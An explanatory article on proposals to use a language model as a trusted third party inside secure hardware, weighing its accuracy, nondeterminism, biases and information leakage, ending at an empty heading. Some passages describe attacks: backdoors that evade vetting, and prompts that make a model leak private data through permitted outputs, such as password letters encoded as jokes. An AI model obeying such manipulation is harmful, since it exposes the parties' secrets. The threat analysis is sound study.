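# Language models as trusted third parties: errors, leaks and manipulation

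## The proposal: a language model as the party everyone trusts

A trusted third party is someone to whom several parties give private data so that each of them learns only an agreed result. Notaries, escrow agents and auditors do this kind of work, but they learn everyone's secrets in the process. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have looked for ways to compute such results without a third party. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, a paper from Google, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) instead propose using a language model as the third party. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. The parties would submit their data, the model would answer one question they had agreed on beforehand, and none of the data would be kept afterwards.

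They call the whole set-up a trusted capable model environment, or TCME. The model at its centre is the mediating model. The parties who submit data to it are the participants, and any of them may be hostile to the others. In 2025 the proposal had not been implemented, but Duddu and He (2026) have since built a prototype, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

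### Comparing two fortunes

The standard example dates from 1982, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without either revealing their wealth. The oldest solution is a human go-between. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes a version with incomes in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, a blog post of March 2025. Alice and Bob whisper their incomes to the go-between, who announces whose is greater. This works for any question that a person can understand, but the go-between learns both incomes. Schneier also assumes that Alice and Bob both want the true answer. The technical solutions need the same assumption, since neither cryptography nor special hardware can detect that someone has entered a false number.

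Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs without a go-between and learn only the result. The usual method for two parties is the garbled circuit. The millionaires write the comparison as a circuit of logic gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one. Alice encrypts every gate's truth table and her own input, and sends them to Bob. Bob gets the keys that match the bits of his own fortune by oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides his choice of keys from Alice and the other keys from him. He then works through the circuit gate by gate without seeing any intermediate value unencrypted, and Alice gives him the key to decrypt the final answer.

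Two related techniques come up often. With homomorphic encryption, one party encrypts her data, another computes on the encrypted data without being able to read it, and only the first can decrypt the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true, for instance that a sealed figure is above a million, without revealing anything else.

The millionaires could also put their trust in a machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a running program and its memory from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and the machine's owner. Each millionaire sends an encrypted figure into the TEE, a short program inside decrypts and compares the two, and only the answer comes out. They still need to know that the program inside is the one they chose. Attestation supplies this: the hardware signs a statement of what is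 running, which Duddu and He write as

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the program that changes if anyone alters even one character. The nonce is a new random number that the verifier picks for each request, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The signing key never leaves the chip. Each millionaire checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they read beforehand. They now trust a chip maker instead of a person, and they must also hope that the chip leaks nothing through timing or power use. Such hardware has a mixed record on these leaks.

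### What the participants agree on

A TCME starts from the same formal setting as multi-party computation. Participants P1 to Pn hold private data x1 to xn and want the value y = F(x1, …, xn), where F is the agreed function, the question they want the model to answer. The result should be correct, meaning that y is the output of F on those data. It should also be private, meaning that no participant learns anything about another's data beyond what y itself reveals, which the usual definition in cryptography allows. In a TCME, each participant sends data to the environment and the mediating model works out the answer, whereas in multi-party computation the parties exchange messages among themselves.

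Before that, they settle four things. For the millionaires Shumailov and colleagues suggest:

- a model, such as Google's open-weight Gemma;
- a prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise;
- input constraints: A and B must be 32-bit integers;
- output constraints: only the words "first" and "second" may leave.

An output constraint is a rule that something other than the model enforces. If the model printed Bob's fortune, the filter would stop it.

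The environment must meet three requirements. The first is statelessness, which means that nothing from one use survives into the next, so the model cannot later leak data from that use or treat a participant differently because of earlier dealings. The second is explicit information flow control, which means that the routes by which data enter and leave are fixed in advance, and that participants can verify that the right model, prompt and constraints are in force. The third is a trustworthy and capable model, which can do the task and behaves as the participants expect.

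The paper describes an imaginary machine that would meet all its requirements. The model is a piece of hardware that the participants X-ray and compare with its blueprints. Its memory is volatile, and a hardware procedure wipes it. A Faraday cage blocks stray signals, and the machine can output only a number from 1 to 10. Shumailov and colleagues write that all the required properties are only partly achievable at present. For now, they recommend a TEE under a host that all participants accept, with further TEEs to check inputs and outputs and a reset after each computation. They acknowledge that this replaces one trusted third party with another. In their view, the gain is that participants rely on the design of a system that cannot keep or pass on their data, rather than on a person's honesty.

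The threat model favours the defender. It assumes that the environment is secure and isolated, including input cleaning and output filtering, and that the mechanism controlling information flow is correctly built and tamper-proof. It also assumes that someone has vetted the model before deployment and found it good enough at the task and free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off). Finally, it assumes that monitoring tools can halt the run if they detect an attack.

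The strongest of these assumptions is probably that the model has been vetted. A backdoor is designed to stay inactive until its trigger appears, so a vetter who does not know the trigger can run many tests without finding it. If all the assumptions hold, the only remaining threat is a hostile participant, since the model and the environment it runs in are both sound. Dropping the assumptions one at a time brings back most of the ways such a system could fail.

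### Why not encrypt the whole thing?

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that Yao's original problem does not need a language model. They also work through a slightly harder case that cryptography handles well, in which two companies want to know how much their target age groups overlap. Each company writes its targets as a row of bits, so one aiming at the first two of five age ranges writes [1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. The circuit that compares the rows needs one AND gate per range and an adder to count the matches. Finer ranges or more attributes make the circuit larger, and the computation required grows in proportion.

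The case for using a language model starts with questions that nobody can express as a circuit. Schneier's examples are which of two manuscripts has more sex scenes and which of two business plans is the riskier investment. Duddu and He give a medical example in which one party holds a note about a 54-year-old smoker with chest pain on exertion, relieved by rest, and a mildly raised cardiac marker, and the other party wants to know whether the symptoms fit stable angina. Circuits can express a comparison, a threshold or an exact match, but these operations aren't enough to interpret a doctor's note.

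The argument has a gap, though. A language model is a very large piece of arithmetic, so the participants could in principle run it under encryption, without the TEE. In practice, this is too slow. In work that Duddu and He cite, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) under multi-party computation. They put the slowdown from a TEE at less than 7 per cent.

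Encrypted inference is slow, and faster chips only partly solve the problem. Under the form of homomorphic encryption that most of these systems use, each multiplication uses up part of a fixed budget, which must be restored by a slow refresh called bootstrapping when it runs out. Language models also need functions such as exponentials and reciprocals, which take longer than sums and products because the system has to approximate them with long chains of multiplications. *ROSETTA* (2026) identifies these functions as the main bottleneck in the layers where they occur, and uses a second encryption scheme for some of them. Multi-party computation instead requires heavy network traffic. Duddu and He cite 285 gigabytes for one system and 60 for another.

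Engineers have cut the times considerably in 2026. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) speeds up encrypted generation by letting the model reuse its stored work on earlier tokens, as unencrypted models do. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) address the earlier stage, in which the model reads the prompt.

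| Source | Technique | Model | What the clock measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by Duddu and He | Multi-party computation | LLaMA-7B | Producing one token | about 5 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Producing one token | under 100 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 tokens, one GPU | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 private tokens, one GPU | 85 seconds |
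| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 private tokens, eight GPUs | 22 seconds |

For a mediating model, the reading times matter most, because there may be a lot of data to read even when the answer is a single word. A prompt of 128 tokens is about a hundred words. At the speed in the last row, 100,000 tokens of source code would take nearly five hours on eight GPUs if the time grew in proportion to the length, but it grows faster than that. This is slow but not absurd for a yearly inspection. However, the model is small, and a TCME needs one that is good at the task. These systems also protect only one client's prompt from one server. Several participants who distrust each other would have to hold the decryption key jointly, which requires an additional protocol.

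Another line of work comes much closer to practical speeds by adding a trust assumption. *SIGMA*, a two-party system from 2024, ran a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters in 44 seconds. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, report a protocol 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. Their protocol scales to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and requires no more of the servers than ordinary inference does, but it serves a single client and needs two servers that do not collude. Whoever picks the two server operators must again judge people's honesty, though less trust is needed because neither operator learns anything alone.

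Cryptography therefore cannot yet do this job, though it is getting closer. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving on TEEs, still considers the cryptographic overheads impractical for large models. Even without those overheads, encryption would replace only the TEE. A model that gives a wrong answer or includes a secret in its reply would do the same under encryption.

### Four uses, and one in detail

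Shumailov and colleagues describe four applications. In the first, research groups who fear they are working on the same problem submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing. In another, a landlord wants to know whether business tenants have wrecked the premises, without watching them all day, so the model reviews the day's camera recordings and outputs YES only for severe damage. A third uses the model for attestation. A user wants assurance about a program in a TEE, but part of the code is proprietary, so a public model reads that part and checks it against the user's concerns. This gives the user what Shumailov and colleagues call a soft guarantee.

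The remaining example is a regulator's audit. The regulator wants to know whether a company keeps its data protection promises, such as not storing unencrypted passwords. The company wants to keep its business secrets private. The two sides agree on a model and a prompt and build both into the system, together with an output template. The model gets the code that describes the company's system and access to the database. The input constraints rule out anything that would change the state of the company's system. The prompt tells the model to output YES only if the company stores private user data in a way "that would endanger the customer in case of compromise". The system can release only YES or NO, and both sides receive a notice if the answer is YES.

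The design is attractive, and the inspection problem is fairly typical. But the company supplies all the private data and has every reason to hope for a NO, while the regulator supplies only the question. Since a notice goes out only on a YES, a regulator who knows that the audit ran and receives no notice can infer that the answer was NO.

The wording is also imprecise. A model could literally satisfy an instruction to output YES *only if* some condition holds by always answering NO. Nobody means it that way, and a capable model will not take it that way, but the two sides have not written down what they do mean. Suppose the company scrambles its passwords with a method that experts consider outdated, or encrypts them and keeps the key in the same database. The regulator and the company could disagree in good faith about whether that endangers the customer, and the agreed function does not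 settle the question.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees of a TCME are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, which come with formal definitions and proofs. They regard part of this weakness as permanent, because human language is too imprecise to always map the desired computation to a mathematical function F. This is a more serious problem than its place in a section on limitations suggests, because the formal setting defines a correct result as the output of F. If no exact F exists, "correct" can only mean whatever the participants would accept on reflection, and participants with opposed interests may accept different results. There are difficulties even where F is exact. The paper's one experiment, in which a model checked the colouring of graphs, went poorly.

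### Is it just another trusted program?

Schneier called the proposal "mostly science fiction today" but welcomed it as a fascinating thought experiment. He thought a model had two advantages over a human go-between, because people can audit its processing and delete it when the work is done. He also thought Alice and Bob could reasonably trust a model with such questions, since they can take it into their own lab and test it "a gazillion times" until they are satisfied. The first reader to comment was less impressed, and pointed out that for the income question Alice and Bob could agree on a programming language and a trivial program that asks for both figures, prints the result and forgets the rest.

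A post on the paravirtualization blog the following month, *Artificial Intelligences as Trusted Third Parties (AI as TTPs)* (2025), generalises that complaint. It argues that a TCME "seems to be indistinguishable from any other trusted program". Access control, encryption, control over what enters and leaves, and limits on how much an output reveals about any one record already exist and apply to any computation, so on this view the proposal is a new combination of old techniques.

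The objection is right about the TEE, which isolates a payroll script exactly as it isolates a language model. Attestation, resets and output filters also work the same way for both. The objection is also right about the millionaires' problem, where the trivial program costs less to run and is always correct.

It goes wrong because of what runs inside the TEE. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, describes a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that "a (correctly constructed) program does what it is told". This guarantee depends on the program being correctly constructed, which Alice and Bob can establish for the comparison program. They have a specification (print "first" if A is larger than B), can read the few lines of code against it, and can test awkward cases such as equal incomes. The attested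 fingerprint is then useful because it ties the program in the TEE to the one they checked.

A fingerprint of a language model ties the model in the TEE to a file of several billion numbers. Nobody can check those numbers against a specification, and for a question like "which plan is riskier?" nobody has a specification. The participants can be certain which model answered and still have little idea whether it answered well. A TCME therefore needs everything that an ordinary trusted program needs, plus some other reason to believe the model's answers are good. The lack of a specification is also the source of the TCME's appeal, since participants would only want a model for questions that nobody can specify.

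Schneier's gazillion tests are meant to replace the missing specification. They cover the inputs that Alice and Bob thought of while they were still on good terms, but a hostile participant picks an input later, knowing which model will process it.

Shumailov and colleagues briefly mention a way to reduce part of the problem, which is to have the model write a program that runs in its own enclave. If the participants read the program first, they can check what it will do. In the regulator's audit, such a program could search a database for passwords stored in plain text, but it could not decide what endangers a customer.

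## Getting the answer right

People who use a language model ordinarily can catch many of its mistakes by checking its sources, as when someone who doubts a summary of a contract reads the contract. But the participants in a TCME have only their own data and the answer. If the mediating model tells Alice that Bob's business plan is the riskier investment, she can't check, because the arrangement exists to keep Bob's plan from her. In the regulator's audit, the company holds all the data and may know that a YES is false, but it can't prove this without showing the regulator the code it wanted to keep private.

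Nobody can appeal an answer either, because the environment erases the data and the model's working after each use. The participants could submit everything again if they all agree and have kept the same data, but that would produce a second answer rather than a review of the first. Erasure also prevents anyone from counting the model's mistakes afterwards, so almost everything the participants know about its accuracy has to come from tests they run beforehand on cases where someone knows the right answer.

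### A test that went badly

Shumailov and colleagues included one such test in their proposal, using a task from the literature on zero-knowledge proofs. A graph is a set of nodes with lines, called edges, between some of them. A valid 3-colouring gives each node one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Finding a valid colouring can be very hard, but checking one is easy because it only requires comparing the two colours at the ends of each edge.

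Shumailov and colleagues generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes, with a 10 per cent chance of an edge between any two nodes, so even the largest had only about 30 edges on average. They gave each graph and a colouring to Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small, fast Google model from 2024, and told it to output YES if the colouring was correct and NO otherwise, without writing code. They report that 83 per cent of its YES answers were right (precision), that it answered YES to 14 per cent of the correct colourings (recall), and that 35 per cent of all its answers were right (accuracy).

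They found the precision somewhat reassuring. How reassuring it should be depends on the share of colourings that were correct, p, which can be calculated from the reported recall (14 per cent), precision (83 per cent) and accuracy (35 per cent). Correct YES answers make up 0.14p of all cases, and false YES answers make up another 0.029p. The accuracy is then 0.14p + (1 − p − 0.029p), and setting this equal to 0.35 gives p ≈ 0.73. Rounding in the reported figures can change this by about one percentage point either way.

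| Per 1,000 colourings | Model answered YES | Model answered NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct colouring | 102 | 629 | 731 |
| Wrong colouring | 21 | 248 | 269 |
| Total | 123 | 877 | 1,000 |

A program that always printed YES would have had a precision of 73 per cent, only ten points below the model's, and an accuracy of 73 per cent, more than double the model's. The NO answers were even less informative. Of the 877 colourings that got a NO, 72 per cent were correct, almost exactly the share among all the colourings, so a NO gave the user almost no information about whether a colouring was correct.

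The prompt may partly explain the errors. It specifies colours 1 to 3, but its example uses 0, 1 and 2. If the test colourings were also numbered from 0, a model that applied the rule literally would have rejected most of them.

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not capable enough for a TCME. They also noticed that the models wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than they checked one correctly themselves.

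### Exact checks in 2026

The test is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and the prompt gave it no room to work through the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a very similar check on twelve open-weight models. The puzzles were 3-SAT formulas, which are lists of clauses that each name three conditions, at least one of which must hold. A proposed solution sets every variable to true or false, and checking it means looking for a clause that fails.

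When the models had to answer in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance once right and wrong solutions counted equally. Some accepted nearly everything and others rejected nearly everything. When the models could write out their working, eleven of them rejected between 90 and 100 per cent of the 2,287 wrong solutions. Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, rejected 0.2 per cent of them when answering in one word and 97 per cent when writing out its working. A high rejection rate alone is weak evidence of accuracy, as Gemini-1.5-Flash also rejected 92 per cent of the wrong colourings. But on single clauses, where the scoring weighted both kinds of mistake equally, the same eleven models scored between 67 and 100 per cent.

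Letting the model reason at length in a TCME has little downside, because the output constraint applies only to what leaves the environment. The model can write pages of reasoning inside and still release a single word.

The wording of the task matters as much. Kawada and Kellis also gave the models a formula with a proposed solution and asked them to solve it. When the proposed solution was wrong, each of the twelve models adopted it at least 93 per cent of the time, including solutions it had rejected when asked only to check them.

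In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) found the same gap in much newer models. They wrote engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Half of the designs were physically impossible because the load or speed exceeded a limit that two independent solvers had computed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, some only 0.01 per cent beyond the limit, and wrongly rejected none of the 70 possible ones. But Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, rejected just 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it calculated the limits accurately in separate questions. When Yang and Wang asked it only whether a new set of designs was feasible, it rejected all 40 impossible ones and none of the possible ones.

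In 27 of the bad replies, all from Opus 5 or its predecessor Opus 4.8, the text stated or printed the violation while the status field read "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would notice the contradiction, but in a TCME the output constraint would remove the explanation and release only the status. The participants should therefore ask only for the check, and test the exact wording they plan to use.

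Models still struggle when they have to search for a solution or show that none exists. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 329 such problems of 39 types, including graph colourability, all of which at least one leading model had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 67 per cent of them without tools and 81 per cent with access to Python and standard solvers. With the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 18.5 to 70.5 per cent. Both models have stronger successors, and the selection makes the set harder. Even so, it is harder for a mediating model to establish that there is no conflict between two large sets of data than to check a proposed answer.

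### The same question, asked twice

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the engineer Horace He traces most of the variation to how busy the server is.

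Rounding can change a model's answer to the same prompt. Computers hold the model's numbers at limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of a long sum affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches to use the chip efficiently. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their requests can change the order of the additions and slightly change the probability of each token. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the model can pick a different one, and the rest of the answer builds on it.

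Thinking Machines sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All thousand matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand replies were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a thousand requests in a test on a smaller model, though little effort had gone into optimising it.

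A TCME that runs on its own machine and takes one case at a time would avoid most of this, but one that shares a server would need the slower software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also change the output. It also reports that in models that reason at length, a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought and a less accurate answer. Alice may therefore get a different answer from the same model file in the TEE than she got when testing it in her own lab.

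Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often such differences change a verdict. Four models compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, ten times per pair, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On one benchmark, two runs of the same comparison disagreed 0.13 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly 10 per cent on some of the tests. The disagreements were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on roughly seven comparisons in eight, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time. All four models ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not isolate the cause.

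The unstable cases are probably the close ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judging model changed its verdict between runs only when its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A leaderboard averages thousands of comparisons, so this noise mostly cancels out, and Gemini's top places stayed the same in every run. But participants in a TCME ask one question and get one answer, so the noise can't average out for them.

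A model's verdicts flip more often when its temperature is above zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of verdicts that flipped from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Which submission comes first

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. When it compares two business plans, one of them has to come first in the prompt, and the order can decide the result.

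In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these, and the first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary in 273 of its 329 order-dependent pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker leaning. Yet Haiku was the steadiest model in Ayyagari's re-runs. The two studies used different material, but together they give reason not to treat repeatability as a sign of accuracy.

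Order bias is strongest when the two submissions are of similar quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Consistent with this, when Ayyagari swapped the order of answers from two models of clearly different strength, Haiku still picked the same overall winner. So order will rarely make a terrible plan win, but it may well decide between two decent ones, which is when the participants most need a neutral judge.

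The phrasing of the question can also affect the answer. The same survey cites tests on maths comparisons in which words such as "more" or "less" biased the models' answers towards that word, although the questions were logically equivalent. "Is A riskier than B?" and "Is B less risky than A?" may therefore get conflicting answers. Scoring each plan separately does not remove all bias, because a model that picks a score from a list can favour certain positions in the list, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports for six models on four datasets.

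Style is harder to deal with. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that models prefer their own writing, possibly because they favour any text they find predictable. It also reviews evidence that they give lower scores to writing in languages with little training data. If Bob drafted his plan with the same model that later compares the plans, he could gain an unintended advantage. A small firm that writes in Swahili could lose points for reasons unrelated to risk.

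To guard against order effects, the environment can simply run the comparison in both orders and release a verdict only if the two results agree. The participants then have to allow a third output, such as "no clear difference", and decide beforehand what they will do if they get it.

### When the question has no exact answer

These measurements assume that a right answer exists. If the agreed function is vague, the model has to interpret it, and may do so in a way neither side would have chosen.

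Yang and Wang found a small case of this. Their beam problems did not specify which of two steel sections sets the strength at a support where the two meet. In engineering theory, the weaker one does. In 21 replies that accepted an impossible beam, the models had used the stronger section, which in most cases made the design possible. For designs that were possible anyway, they used the weaker section. The vague wording was only part of the cause, because Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20 impossible beams after Yang and Wang stated the rule.

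One worry about using a language model as an auditor is that, if the description of a company's systems doesn't quite add up, the model might assume whatever makes the question answerable and then report NO. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), three recent models usually mentioned the flaw in a problem and then answered a repaired version of it. Adding a status field that could read "flawed" made three of four models reject more of the flawed problems, though the test used only nine such problems. A model that can output only YES or NO can't report that the question doesn't fit the data.

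Different models also settle vague questions differently. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should be better than the other, based mostly on makers' product tiers and public rankings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of these orderings held in every run, but only 8 held under every judge that evaluated them. When nobody can tell which judge is right, the choice of mediating model partly decides the answer, so participants with opposed interests have a reason to fight over that choice.

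### What a YES is worth

Suppose the regulator and the company have agreed on a precise rule, and the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of violators and 95 per cent of compliant firms. Suppose also that 2 per cent of firms break the rule and the regulator audits 10,000 firms.

There are 200 violators, and the model catches 190. There are also 9,800 compliant firms, and it wrongly answers YES for 5 per cent of them, which is 490. The regulator receives 680 YES verdicts, of which 190 are true:

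P(violation | YES) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

Nearly three in four accusations are false. The model is equally accurate on both groups, but the compliant group is 49 times larger, so false accusations outnumber the violations it catches. A NO is more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,320 are wrong. But most of that reliability comes from violations being rare. A regulator who assumed that every firm was compliant would be right 98 per cent of the time.

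If the regulator fines every firm that gets a YES, the scheme is unfair. If a YES leads to a human inspection, the scheme can be useful, because inspectors visit 680 firms instead of 10,000 and still find 95 per cent of the violators. However, 490 compliant firms must then open their systems to a person, which the TCME was supposed to spare them. A regulator could also limit the audit to firms already under suspicion. If 30 per cent of those are violators, 89 per cent of the YES verdicts are correct.

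Otherwise the model has to be very good at clearing innocent firms. For nine in ten YES verdicts to be true at the original violation rate of 2 per cent, it would have to clear about 99.8 per cent of compliant firms. Even if the model raised no false alarms in testing, the regulator would need about 1,400 compliant test cases to be 95 per cent confident that its false alarm rate was low enough. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had a perfect score on 70 valid designs, but that is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent. At that rate, a model that caught every violator would still be wrong in two of every three accusations.

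### More runs and more models

Running the model several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce errors. This works better when the errors are random than when the runs share the same ones.

Suppose each run has an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each firm. The majority of three runs is then wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time, and the majority of five only 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the model always gets the same 4 per cent of firms wrong, perhaps because their code uses an unusual but safe design, and only the remaining errors are random. One run is still right 95 per cent of the time, so a test that runs each case once can't distinguish the two situations.

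| Share of YES verdicts that are true | One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors random | 28% | 74% | 95% |
| Most errors shared between runs | 28% | 33% | 33% |

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) describes the problem in general terms for a system that accepts an answer only if every check passes. Let V be the chance that a single check passes a particular wrong answer. With t independent checks, a wrong answer gets through with probability E[Vᵗ], the average of Vᵗ over all wrong answers. If V is 0.05 for every wrong answer, three checks let through about one in 8,000. If V is 1 for one in 20 wrong answers and 0 for the rest, the average V is still 0.05, but one in 20 wrong answers gets through no matter how many checks there are.

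Real models seem closer to the second case. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer every time on about seven comparisons in eight, so if it was wrong on any of those, more runs would only have repeated the mistake. Making the software fully deterministic removes any benefit from repetition, unless the runs differ in some other way. Swapping the order of the submissions is a useful difference because it makes the order bias push in opposite directions. It does not correct a bias towards fluent English. When the question is vague, a majority shows only which interpretation the model chooses most often.

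The participants also need to set the number of runs before they start. Suppose a borderline company has a 30 per cent chance of a NO on any one run. If it can ask for a repeat whenever it gets a YES, it has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one NO in five attempts.

Using several different models should help more, as long as they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judging models. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), those ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate models' errors were more correlated, at 0.56, and these models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most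 1.8 independent judges. Some correlation is unavoidable because some cases are hard for every model, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accounts for difficulty and still reports correlated errors that weaken the panel.

The best panels in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones, which a TCME can't easily do. Shumailov and colleagues point out that running a TCME in a TEE effectively restricts it to open models, because full attestation is impractical for a model whose weights are secret. That rules out the commercial half of the mixture, as well as the two models with perfect scores on the beams and disks.

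## What a permitted answer can reveal

Even a correct answer reveals some private information. When Alice learns that she is richer than Bob, she also learns that his fortune is smaller than hers, and no protocol could prevent this. If the environment can release |Y| different answers, a single answer reveals at most log₂|Y| bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

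A YES or NO carries at most one bit. A number from 1 to 10, the only output of the imaginary machine Shumailov and colleagues describe, carries about 3.3 bits. A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 3,300 bits, enough for sixty 16-digit card numbers. Ordinary prose uses only a small part of that capacity, but a manipulated model can produce other kinds of text.

This limit holds whatever the words mean, which is its main advantage over a filter that searches the text for secrets. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes an attacker who asks a company's assistant whether a password contains the letter A, and tells it to reply with a joke for yes and a weather update for no. Neither reply contains any part of the password, so a text filter doesn't detect the leak.

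The count of possible answers has to include everything a participant can observe. If the environment sends a notice only on a YES, silence counts as a second answer. Error messages and "no clear difference" count as answers too. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system in which a small model on the user's computer reads a private document and drafts text, and a large cloud model accepts or rejects each draft without having read the document. A six-digit code from the document never appeared in the final answers, but in 5 of 48 sessions the whole code reached the cloud in rejected drafts. The timing and length of a reply can also leak information.

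### What the right answer has to reveal

While log₂|Y| is a worst case, mutual information measures what an answer gives away on average. It builds on entropy, the average uncertainty about a secret X, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The mutual information between the secret and the answer is the uncertainty that the answer removes, where H(X | Y) is what remains once the answer is known:

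I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

On average, an answer reveals at most log₂|Y| bits, where Y is the set of permitted answers, and often much less. If 2 per cent of firms break a regulator's rule, a perfectly accurate YES or NO on whether a firm breaks it reveals only 0.14 bits on average, because the regulator already expected a NO. The amount varies widely between firms, from 0.03 bits for a NO to 5.6 bits for a YES.

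Some of this disclosure is intended. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) uses the term "acceptable leakage" for what someone can infer from the public output, and notes that it arises both with a trusted third party and in multi-party computation. This leakage can reveal a private input exactly. If two colleagues compute their average salary, each can double the result and subtract their own salary to get the other's. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the leak comes from the result they agreed to compute.

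The amount of information an answer reveals also depends on what the participants enter. If Alice enters the smallest number the environment accepts, the answer is "second" whatever Bob has, and she learns nothing. If she enters a figure that Bob is equally likely to be above or below, she learns a full bit. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) measures such leaks by treating each private input as a random variable whose probability distribution all parties know. This assumption is reasonable for fortunes or age ranges, but nobody can write down the probability distribution of business plans. For most questions that need a language model, the participants therefore can't calculate the mutual information and have to count the permitted answers instead.

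A mediating model can also reveal things that the right answer would not, either because it misjudges what is private or because a participant has manipulated it. Duddu and He point out that isolating the hardware doesn't prevent this, because the data leave in the answer. Purely random mistakes don't harm privacy, because they reduce how much an answer can reveal. A one-bit answer that is wrong 5 per cent of the time carries at most 0.71 bits, compared with at most one bit if it is always right.

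An output constraint limits how much information a model reveals, but not what that information is about, so a permitted answer can still depend on the wrong part of the data. Suppose a model has to say which of two plans is riskier, and a filter allows only "first" or "second". Alice gets the model to say "first" if Bob's plan mentions a merger and "second" if it doesn't. She still gets only one bit, but it tells her whether Bob's plan mentions a merger instead of which plan is riskier.

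### Five age ranges and a float

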